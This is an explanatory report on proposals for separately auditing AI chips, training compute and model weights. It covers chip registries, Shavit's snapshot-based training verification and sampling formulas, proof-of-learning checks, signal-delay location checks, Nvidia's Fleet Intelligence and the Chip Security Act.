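# Separate Independent Audits of AI Chips, Training Compute and Model Weights

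## What are the three stages, and what would separate audits of them mean?

Separate auditing of AI chips, training compute and model weights is a possible arrangement for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence. One outside party would account for the specialised chips, another would check what those chips computed when a company trained a model, and a third would examine who holds the finished model and how well they guard it. Chips, training compute and weights count as "stages" because a model passes through them in that order and a different company may control each. The idea draws on recent research on governing AI through its hardware and on the much older practice of auditing in finance and manufacturing.

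### From chip design to weight file

An AI chip is a data-centre processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100. The company that designs the chip decides how fast it runs and which security features it has. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, at over 90 per cent. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. One foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the circuit patterns, TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

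The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then joins the processor to high-speed memory, usually from another manufacturer, inside a single package. A server maker mounts several of these packages in one machine with a power supply and network connections; Nvidia's DGX server holds eight. Next, a data-centre operator buys the servers and wires them into a cluster. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster with 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues estimate draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

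Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of such clusters outside China. As of early 2024, most AI developers rented their clusters, though a few companies, including Google and Meta, were large enough to own theirs. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, went further and said that the data centre and the developer are almost always separate companies. The operator controls the doors, the electricity and the network, while the developer controls the code, the data and the settings of the model it trains there.

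Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). To a first approximation it is a product:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A cluster of 20,000 H100s, each rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, performs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An inventory of the cluster gives the number of chips and their rated speed, but not how long they ran or what share of that speed they achieved. It also does not show whether the chips trained one large model, trained several small ones, or answered customers' questions. Most AI computing is used to run finished models rather than train new ones. Anyone who wants to know what a cluster trained therefore needs records from the operator,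 the developer or the chips themselves.

Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues suggest perhaps a few dozen chips for a single copy of a large model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. During training, the developer saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model, so an audit of weights needs to cover checkpoints too.

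Custody of weights means control over where they are stored, who can read them and who can authorise their use. Several companies can share custody. For example, a cloud operator may own the disks while the developer holds the encryption keys. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions another arrangement, in which a developer transfers custom weights to a data centre under a customer's control.

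Two technical tools recur in proposals for checking chips, compute and weights. A hash commitment is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file, which the developer computes with a mathematical function and gives to someone else. Anyone with access to the file can later repeat the calculation and compare the results. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ, yet the fingerprint does not reveal the weights. An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity, software or state. Others can check it, typically against a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines the two in a design where chips log fingerprints of the weights in their memory and attest that they are running the logging software. However, a matching fingerprint does not show whether a second copy of the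 weights exists, and an attestation covers only the device that made it.

### The weight file beside the hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern computing power more easily than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties. It is detectable and excludable (its holder can keep others from using it), it is quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rate the trained model on the same scale:

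| Property | Computing power | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | High |

A large cluster is hard to hide. It can use as much power as tens of thousands of American households, fill a building the size of several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its builder needs permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding the building does not identify the models inside it. A weight file has no comparable physical footprint. It gives off no heat when stored on a disk, and its owner needs nobody's permission to store it.

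The difference in excludability between chips and model weights is clearest after a break-in. An operator who discovers intruders on a cluster can expel them, which immediately ends their use of the chips, but they keep any weights they have copied. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that one user's computation takes up capacity that others then cannot use, while any number of people can run copies of the same weights. The trained model's middling score makes sense while the developer keeps the weights secret, because secrecy does exclude people, but it fits badly once the weights are public.

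Chips have serial numbers, and engineers can measure their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. The size of a weight file is a poor guide to what the model can do, and no measurement of the file reveals how many copies exist. This is the main difficulty for any scheme that treats the stages alike. A hardware inventory can reveal that a chip has been stolen, but even a perfect inventory of the developer's storage would not reveal that somebody had copied a weight file, because the original would still be there.

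Both columns show concentration, and in chip supply it is unusually strong. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, summarising the work of Sastry and colleagues, notes that some steps have only one to three companies, while each dual-use product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. It adds that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022, so a registry of them could exclude nearly all other electronics. Frontier models also come from few developers; Sastry and colleagues counted tens of organisations. That helps an auditor who visits the developer, but it doesn't help find copies of a model that have left the developer.

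Training compute can be measured, like hardware, but it differs from both chips and weights because it is an event. Chips and weight files still exist when the auditor arrives, but a training run is over, so the auditor must either have watched it or trust some record of it. Each stage therefore needs its own kind of evidence: physical inventory for chips, logs and re-calculation for training, and inspection of security and access for weights.

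### Self-assessment, partner checks and independent audits

The international standard on auditing, ISO 19011, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. ANSI, the American standards institute, sorts audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a business partner examines it, usually a customer auditing a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a body with no direct relationship to either customer or supplier, such as a certification body or a regulator.

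An independent audit of an AI stage needs an auditor that neither runs nor profits from what it examines. The ISO definitions, as the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces them, are too weak for this purpose because they allow even an internal auditor to demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity being audited.

Much of the existing scrutiny does not meet this stricter test. A chip designer that traces its own products is assessing itself. A developer that inspects the security of its cloud provider is a customer checking a supplier. A cloud provider that reviews what its tenant is training knows a great deal about the cluster, but it also earns money from every hour the tenant keeps running. Evidence from any of them may be accurate, and an independent auditor should consider it, but it is not enough on its own. Brundage and colleagues explain that a company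 that decides both when to release a model and whether it is safe enough has a structural conflict of interest, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

### Separation of duties, and the argument over dividing the audits

The standard remedy in finance for this kind of conflict is separation of duties, the rule that no one person should both carry out a transaction and keep or check the record of it. Hiding a fraud then takes at least two people. The textbook case of a firm without this separation is Barings, a British merchant bank that collapsed in 1995. Nick Leeson traded futures for the bank in Singapore, and his superiors also let him run the back office, which settles and records the trades. The Independent reported from the official inquiry that he falsified the books to hide his losses from the head office in London.

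Barings collapsed even though it had auditors. According to the ministerial statement to the House of Commons in Hansard (1995), the auditor of the Singapore subsidiary judged its controls satisfactory even though nobody had separated the duties there. The inquiry also thought that more thorough tests in London would probably have shown how little support there was for Singapore's requests for money, although the London audit for 1994 was still unfinished at the collapse. The case is therefore strong evidence for separating the people who do the work from the people who record it, but much weaker evidence for separating one auditor from another. The revealing evidence was in payments between two parts of the bank, and someone needed to see both ends.

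That further step is to divide the audits of chips, training and weights among separate auditors. The basic argument for it is that a single auditor of all three stages would know where the chips are, how the developer trains its models and how it guards the weights, which would make the auditor a target for spies and a tempting instrument for whoever controlled it. Sastry and colleagues list both the leakage of sensitive information and the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through computing power, and warn that strategic information in a regulator's hands may attract espionage. If the audits are separate, a leak or a corrupt official at one auditor exposes less, because the chip auditor doesn't need to see training code and the weights auditor doesn't need the chips' serial numbers.

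Brundage and colleagues make a related argument about power. They argue that using private auditors under public supervision spreads oversight among institutions "with different incentives, expertise, and failure modes". They are defending a division between governments and private firms, not proposing one auditor per stage. Their reasoning still applies fairly well to separate audits, particularly on expertise, because counting hardware in warehouses and reconstructing a training run require different skills.

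Brundage and colleagues also make the best argument on the other side. They call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of a company and treat the result as if it settled the risk of the whole. An audit can be correct about everything it covered and still mislead. A developer keeps many checkpoints, internal research models and customers' versions alongside its flagship product, and a clean finding on the flagship leaves the others unexamined. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They include hardware partly as a cross-check, because a company that cannot account for its own computing may have lost track of its activities or be trying to deceive the auditor.

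Separate auditors could easily lose that cross-check. Suppose one finds all 20,000 chips in place, another confirms that the declared training run matches its records, and a third finds the declared weights file well guarded. If the declared run used only half of the available chip-hours, no single auditor would have to account for the rest. Brundage and colleagues do allow specialist subcontractors, but under a lead auditor who combines their results. Dividing the work is most attractive if auditors can share their findings but not the raw secrets behind them. Whether they can depends on how much one auditor can conclude from another's findings without seeing the underlying evidence.

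None of the main proposals described above gives each of the three stages its own independent auditor. In Shavit's design, a single "Verifier" checks both the chips' logs and the training records, chip-producing countries watch the supply chain, and the spread of copied weights is outside the scope. The essay in Asterisk would have developers register their training runs in advance, "likely with the same entity" that keeps the chip register, which is close to the opposite of separate auditors. Sastry and colleagues treat a chip registry, reporting by cloud providers and workload monitoring as distinct policy options, but do not assign a separate auditor to each stage. Having different independent auditors for chips, training compute and weights would combine parts of these proposals, and its proponents have not tested them together.

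## How could records from chips, clusters and weights be joined into one check?

Shavit's design addresses chip-hours that no declared training run explains. AI chips would record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory at random moments. An inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip can ask the developer which training run produced those weights. If the developer has no convincing answer, the chip has done undeclared work. Shavit assumes an opponent that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply.

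### Snapshots, transcripts and a directory of owners

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer divides the weights into shards and places one on each chip. Training keeps changing every shard, so a shard at any moment is the product of all the training so far. In Shavit's design, firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) interrupts the chip at random, copies the shard to storage that the developer controls, and calculates its hash. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in an innocent model just before each snapshot. The firmware then either keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust, while the weights stay with the developer.

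An inspector can learn almost nothing from a single shard, not even how many other shards there were. The developer therefore also keeps a training transcript for every run, with the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. Small runs need transcripts too, because an inspector can't tell from a shard how large a run it came from. At first the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to one account of the run.

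Inspectors also need to know which chips exist and who owns them, so Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its final owner. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the listed chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The inspection would also confirm that the owner has not secretly resold the chip.

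A developer can evade the check if any one of these steps is missing. Without the directory, it can train on chips that nobody knows about, and inspectors will find nothing however many of its declared chips they sample. If the chips keep no snapshots, inspectors can count them but have no record of what they computed. Without physical visits, a developer with skilled hackers can disable the logging and report clean results. If nobody tests the transcripts, the developer can invent a harmless training history for a forbidden model. When every step works, inspectors who find one relevant snapshot can establish how much compute the run used, what data the developer used and how the finished model performs on agreed tests.

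### How many chips must inspectors examine?

They don't need to examine every chip, only enough to find at least one from each large run. Shavit gives the number as:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the inspectors want.
- H is the size of training run they want to catch, in FLOP.
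- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

A run of H operations lasting T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random took part with probability H/(aTC). The chip provides evidence only if it saved a snapshot, which happens at least once in Tm days with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection succeeds. The logarithms then give the number of inspections at which the chance that all of them fail drops to 1 − p. The final factor spreads those inspections over the monitoring periods that the run spans.

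Shavit's main example is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which was a projection of future training when he wrote. An H100 performing 10^15 operations per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, about 0.31 per cent of them took part. With one snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1) and monitoring periods of 30 days, a participating chip has a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot from the run, so each inspection has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. Inspectors need about 771 inspections over the year, or 63 in each period, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. The year's inspections cover less than 1 per cent of the owner's chips.

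Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Inspectors who want to enforce a limit exactly must therefore set H to half of it in the formula. But Shavit also assumes that the developer gets every possible operation out of each chip. Real runs achieve less, so they need more chips and are easier to find.

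The same formula can be applied to a very large run of 2025, assumed here to take 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the same 100,000 chips and the other values unchanged, the run would occupy nearly 16,000 chips for a year, and about 14 inspections a year would be enough. These results are calculated for this report and are not published estimates. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use a larger share of the chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Shavit's figure is 24,300 inspections a year, almost a quarter of all the chips.

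Developers could try to evade inspectors by stretching a run over a longer time on fewer chips. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, even if the run takes a hundred times as long, because inspectors get more rounds to find the chips. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, since the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. Collusion between owners is harder to deal with. If twenty companies each lend a few chips to a secret run, an inspection of any one of them will probably miss it, so Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock.

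He estimates how many inspectors that would take. Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of around 10^25 FLOP would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. That staffing level seems manageable, but nobody has tested whether an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, and the estimate leaves out the staff and computers needed to check transcripts.

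The world's stock of chips has also grown beyond what Shavit assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips by the research institute Epoch AI. If all of them were as fast as an H100, the formula would require about 156,000 inspections a year for Shavit's run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but only about 3,100 for the assumed run of 2025. The number of inspections rises with the world's computing power and falls with the size of run that inspectors are looking for. If better algorithms allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute, inspectors will have to look for smaller runs, which will take more inspections.

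### Testing a transcript without repeating the run

An inspector could test a transcript by retraining the whole model, but a government that did so for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. To reduce the computing needed, Shavit borrows a method from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them, starting from the earlier checkpoint and using the recorded data for the recorded number of steps. A segment passes if the distance between the resulting weights and those of the later checkpoint is below a small tolerance.

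Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original method. One crude trick is to claim that a snapshot shows the random weights from which training began, and that no training had yet taken place. A developer could also report one long run as many short ones, each supposedly beginning where the previous one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors can generate the same weights themselves.

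A developer could also attempt a subtler forgery by choosing or altering the data so that training leads towards a model it already has. To prevent this, the developer would submit a hash of the settings and the ordered data before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model often produces its own examples during training. Shavit acknowledges that he has no obvious solution, which leaves a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

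*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment. A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. In experiments with GPT-2 and models from the Pythia family, this extra fit to each batch of data was, on average, greatest at the very next checkpoint. An inspector can therefore measure how well each checkpoint fits a sample of the data that supposedly came just before it, and re-train only the segments that look wrong. The checks use as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. The paper does not claim that the checks are provably secure, and it assumes that the inspector is allowed to see all the data and weights.

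*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) later found that a statistical test of this kind does not reliably reveal data that a developer secretly added. A developer that wanted to give a model a forbidden skill would have such data to hide.

Even an honest re-run will not give identical weights, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001) + (−65504 × 1) + (1 × 0.001). The exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020 and its L40S gives 0, because 65504 is the largest number the 16-bit format can hold, and rounding can lose a thousandth when it is added to a number that large.

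Such differences accumulate over a long training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) traces them to floating-point arithmetic, thousands of parallel threads and differences in how chips organise their memory. Developers can make one type of chip produce consistent results, but the same settings do not make an H100's results match those of an older V100.

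Inspectors can allow for this noise with a tolerance, but it is hard to set one tight enough to catch cheats without failing honest developers. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee re-runs chosen intervals with fixed data, seeds and settings, but small differences between devices may remain. *SciCheck* (2026) derives its tolerance from a training run that the verifying scientist carries out under the same plan. An auditor could hardly afford to do this for a frontier model, unless a much smaller run gave a usable tolerance.

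Badash and colleagues instead remove part of the noise. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add during matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. They then reproduced the chips' results exactly on an ordinary processor in every comparison, including those with 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. An auditor could therefore demand an exact match for these multiplications, provided the auditor knows which type of chip did the original work and the developer's software fixes the order of operations.

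Liu and Sharma come closest to a complete system. Their software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and links the fingerprints in a signed chain, so that nobody can replace one later without breaking the chain. It also repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. If a trainer falsified 500 updates, the chance that none of them would be repeated is roughly 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent.

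Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer with the system and needed at most 11% more memory. That overhead is low enough for ordinary use, but Liu and Sharma ran these tests on two GPUs, and a model with a trillion parameters would be 500 times as large. Their practical version also relies on a sealed program on the trainer's own machines, which they assume the trainer cannot copy or alter. That assumption is reasonable for academic work, but much less so when the trainer is a government hiding a military project.

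### What Shavit leaves outside the design

When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his logging needs and some in places governments could not identify. A secret training run could escape notice if it were small enough to use only these chips and consumer graphics cards. The maximum size of such a run has probably grown since. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, as Koopmanschap and Barten report it, 4.5 million are not tied to a particular company. Network taps and analogue sensors, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among its mechanisms, could still monitor some of the older chips, since neither has to be built into the chip.

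Exemptions create a second group of unmonitored chips, this one with the inspectors' consent. The same processors run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell such jobs from training. He therefore accepts that some chips will have to run without the logging firmware, and limits the guarantee to chips whose owner allows inspectors to monitor them. A developer hiding a training run would want to use the exempt chips. Curtis and Wyckoff, in *A New Model for Compute Center Verification*, add that as AI computation becomes cheaper, chips sold for uses such as medical technology could end up training harmful models.

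The owner also has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and Shavit accepts that a determined owner can defeat a chip's attestation and signed firmware. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector can see, particularly if the manufacturer adds tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors making the random visits therefore have to look for altered chips as well as read logs. He does not claim to have solved attacks earlier in the supply chain, such as a chipmaker secretly helping an owner disable the logging.

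Copied weights can run on consumer hardware, so policing their use would mean monitoring people's personal computers. Shavit leaves copies out of his design partly because he considers that unacceptable. The design can therefore establish that a model exists and how the developer made it, but not where copies of it are.

### What separate bodies would have to pass on

Shavit's plan already has a consortium of governments keep the directory on behalf of all inspectors. The transcripts could also go to a separate body. He proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of machines with no outside connection, which a third party could run or the two sides could oversee jointly. The inspectors supply the hashes, and the developer brings the files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-trains the chosen segments and reports only whether the transcript passed.

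*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement in another field. A public trust would license training data to developers and use proof-of-learning to check that they had trained on no other data. The trust could do the checks itself or leave them to outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

Divided in this way, the three tasks would depend on one another as follows:

| Task | What the body needs | What it passes on |
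|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chip directory | Production and transfer reports from makers and owners | Each owner's list of chips, with serial numbers and models |
| Inspecting chips | The directory, and access to sampled chips | Snapshot hashes and their dates to the transcript checkers; missing chips to the directory |
| Checking transcripts | The snapshot hashes, and the developer's files inside the trusted cluster | A pass or fail, and whether the run obeyed the rules |

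A leak from the transcript checkers would do the most harm, because the developer's weights and data enter their machines, even if no person sees them. The checkers could also give a later weight auditor the hash of the finished model and a list of its checkpoints, so that the auditor knows which files to ask about.

The table assumes that one company both owns the chips and trains the model, as Shavit's "Prover" does. Most developers rent their chips, so the inspectors would usually find a snapshot on one company's chip and have to ask another company for the transcript.

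Errors also carry over from one body to the next. In the example with 771 inspections, the chance of detection was 90 per cent. If the transcript checkers let through one forgery in twenty, the overall chance falls to about 86 per cent. If half of the run takes place on chips missing from the directory, it falls to about 68 per cent, and if all of the run does, it falls to zero. The inspectors could do their own work perfectly and still report far too much confidence because they relied on another body's incomplete directory. The directory's keepers would therefore need to supply an estimate of how many chips they might have missed along with the list.

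### Which parts exist in late 2026

The parts are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection of data centres is possible now. A chip registry would need engineering and political agreement but no new science. Ansari rates proof-of-training, in which he includes Shavit's snapshot firmware, as still needing research, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

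Commercial chips already have some of the foundations. The H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture, starts only with signed firmware and can attest to its state. According to Ansari, the chip's protected mode does not yet extend across the hundreds or thousands of chips in a frontier training run. He cites an estimate that a related mechanism, on-chip metering of operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

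Work on transcripts has progressed faster since Ansari's review in April 2026, because researchers can test software without waiting for a new generation of chips. Liu and Sharma's system runs on models of up to 2 billion parameters. A developer could already use it to give outsiders evidence about a small run the developer chose to declare. Inspectors would still need the snapshot firmware and the directory to find an undeclared run, and neither is in operation yet.

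## Can every advanced AI chip be accounted for?

No authority can currently account for every advanced AI chip, and nobody yet keeps the directory that Shavit's inspectors would sample from. The directory would start as a registry of serial numbers. Auditors could then check its entries by counting chips at the data centre, verifying a digital signature from each chip, or timing how long a chip takes to respond to a distant server.

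### A ledger from factory to scrapyard

A chip registry works much like a warehouse ledger. The designer opens an entry when a chip passes its final test, giving the serial number and model. Every company that later takes possession of the chip reports the transfer, and the entry closes when somebody destroys it. For any owner, the books should satisfy a simple equation:

expected stock = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sold − chips scrapped

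Suppose an operator had 10,000 chips at the last count and has since received 2,000, sold 500 and scrapped 100. It should have 11,400. If an auditor finds 11,250, then 150 are missing, and the serial numbers show which ones. Asking both buyer and seller to report each sale also helps auditors notice when one of them leaves a sale out.

However, the registry contains only what people report. If a buyer and seller collude, their reports will match. An owner can also report a working chip as scrapped and then sell it, so an independent observer would have to watch chips being destroyed. The hardest part may be the initial count, because chips sold before the registry existed have already changed hands, and an owner who bought smuggled ones has a strong reason not to declare them.

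### Counting at the data centre

An auditor can check the ledger by visiting the data centre and reading the chips' serial numbers. The visit should be unannounced, because a warning gives the operator time to hide a shortage. For example, a company with two data centres and too few chips for both could move servers from one to the other before each inspection. The auditor could detect this from the serial numbers, but only if the labels are genuine.

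A random sample is enough here too. If a fraction m of the listed chips is missing and the auditor asks to see n of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is about:

1 − (1 − m)^n

If 200 of 10,000 registered chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This figure holds only if the auditor, rather than the operator, picks the sample from the registry and then asks to see those chips. Sampling from the racks can't reveal missing chips, but it can reveal chips that the owner never declared, so a thorough inspection includes both kinds of sampling.

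Even a perfect count is valid only for the day of the visit, and visits are expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares cheaper options. An auditor could direct an employee with a camera around the building, but the operator can stage the tour or generate the video with AI. IAPS suggests using automatic location checks first and sending people only when something looks wrong.

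The American agency that would send them is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

### Signed answers from the chip

Device attestation makes it harder to pass off a fake as a real chip. The auditor sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it. A recording of an earlier answer won't work because the number is new, and an empty case with a copied label cannot sign anything.

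A valid signature shows that a genuine chip was switched on and reachable during the exchange, but not where the chip was. An operator could forward the auditor's number over the internet to a chip in another country and send back a valid answer. An inspector in the building can prevent this by connecting directly to the machine, while a remote auditor has to time the answer.

### Location from signal delay

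Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The auditor's message has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so a round trip of t milliseconds sets a limit:

maximum length of cable = 200 km × t / 2

If the answer arrives after 10 ms, the chip is at most 1,000 km away along the cable. It is probably closer, because cables bend and the network equipment and chip add delay. The server that sends the message is called a landmark, and its location has to be known and trusted. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer within 10 ms, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 20 ms. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

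An owner can delay a chip's answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. Only fast answers are therefore informative. The landmarks must also be close to the chips. A server in London can't distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, because most of China is nearer to London than Malaysia is. Near a border, it is hard to tell which country a chip is in even with a close landmark. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so an answer would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to prove that the chip was still in Vietnam.

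A fast answer locates the device that holds the secret key, which may not be the chip. If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer near the landmark can answer while the chip works elsewhere. A dedicated radio link would also weaken the distance limit, stretching 1,000 km to 1,500 km, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre. Even a genuine reading covers only one chip at one moment. It does not show whether the other chips in the rack are present, what the chip is computing, or who is using it from abroad. Use from abroad is a matter for the rules on rented computing power.

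A chip's failure to respond is the most difficult result to interpret. IAPS points out that delay checks reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet installed. A smuggled chip on a network without outside connections would not respond, but neither would a spare or broken chip. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline for ordinary reasons, the auditor would have 1,000 unresponsive chips to explain, and a few stolen ones could easily go unnoticed among them.

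IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only version of the timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends combining it with a central registry. Following up on chips that don't respond would be a separate and probably much larger expense.

Engineers interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describe an alternative without landmarks, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that they can still reach one another. These checks would reveal the theft of a few servers without disclosing the data centre's location, but they would not detect a smuggler moving the whole cluster.

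### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia already offers customers a tool with some of these functions, called Fleet Intelligence. In a technical post of 11 May 2026, Nvidia (2026) described it mainly as a way to find faults and idle chips in large data centres. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload levels and errors, and the state of the host machine and its network connections. The service also checks that drivers and firmware are consistent. The agent cannot change settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it sends.

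The data go to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can view an inventory of its chips on a dashboard. For attestation, each chip signs measurements of its own firmware and configuration. A second Nvidia service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on request. According to Nvidia, attestation works only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest it. The H100 can sign such measurements, so the limitation is in the service rather than the chip. Until Nvidia extends attestation to Hopper, an auditor would have much weaker evidence about a very large number of chips already in use.

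How the tool establishes location is less clear. Nvidia's May post mentions grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, but describes no timing check. The Decoder, summarising a December 2025 Reuters report, described a check in which the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The difference matters to an auditor because a location entered by the operator is only a claim, while a timed and signed answer is a measurement that the operator would find hard to fake.

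Nvidia's monitoring software was at first voluntary for most customers. Skye Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it, and that Nvidia could not switch off a chip found in the wrong country. In 2026, Nvidia reportedly began to require the software for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which gives them preferred access to chips.

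On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to show their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's total. The requirement should increase that share, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

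It is also unclear who at Nvidia acts on the data. After a closed interview with the company's top lawyer on 2 December, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export-control compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer two days earlier. Better staffing would not settle whether the company that sells the chips can count as an independent auditor of them.

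### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement since May 2025, when members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. Its main House sponsor then offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods for chips sent abroad:

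- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or by another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's second option, "attestation", is a statement from the company rather than a signature from the chip. An American company that wants to use it must certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The company is still assessing itself, so one with poor records could certify this in good faith and be wrong. Commerce may choose different methods for different regions and companies, so it could accept statements from a large American cloud provider and demand inspections of a little-known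 reseller.

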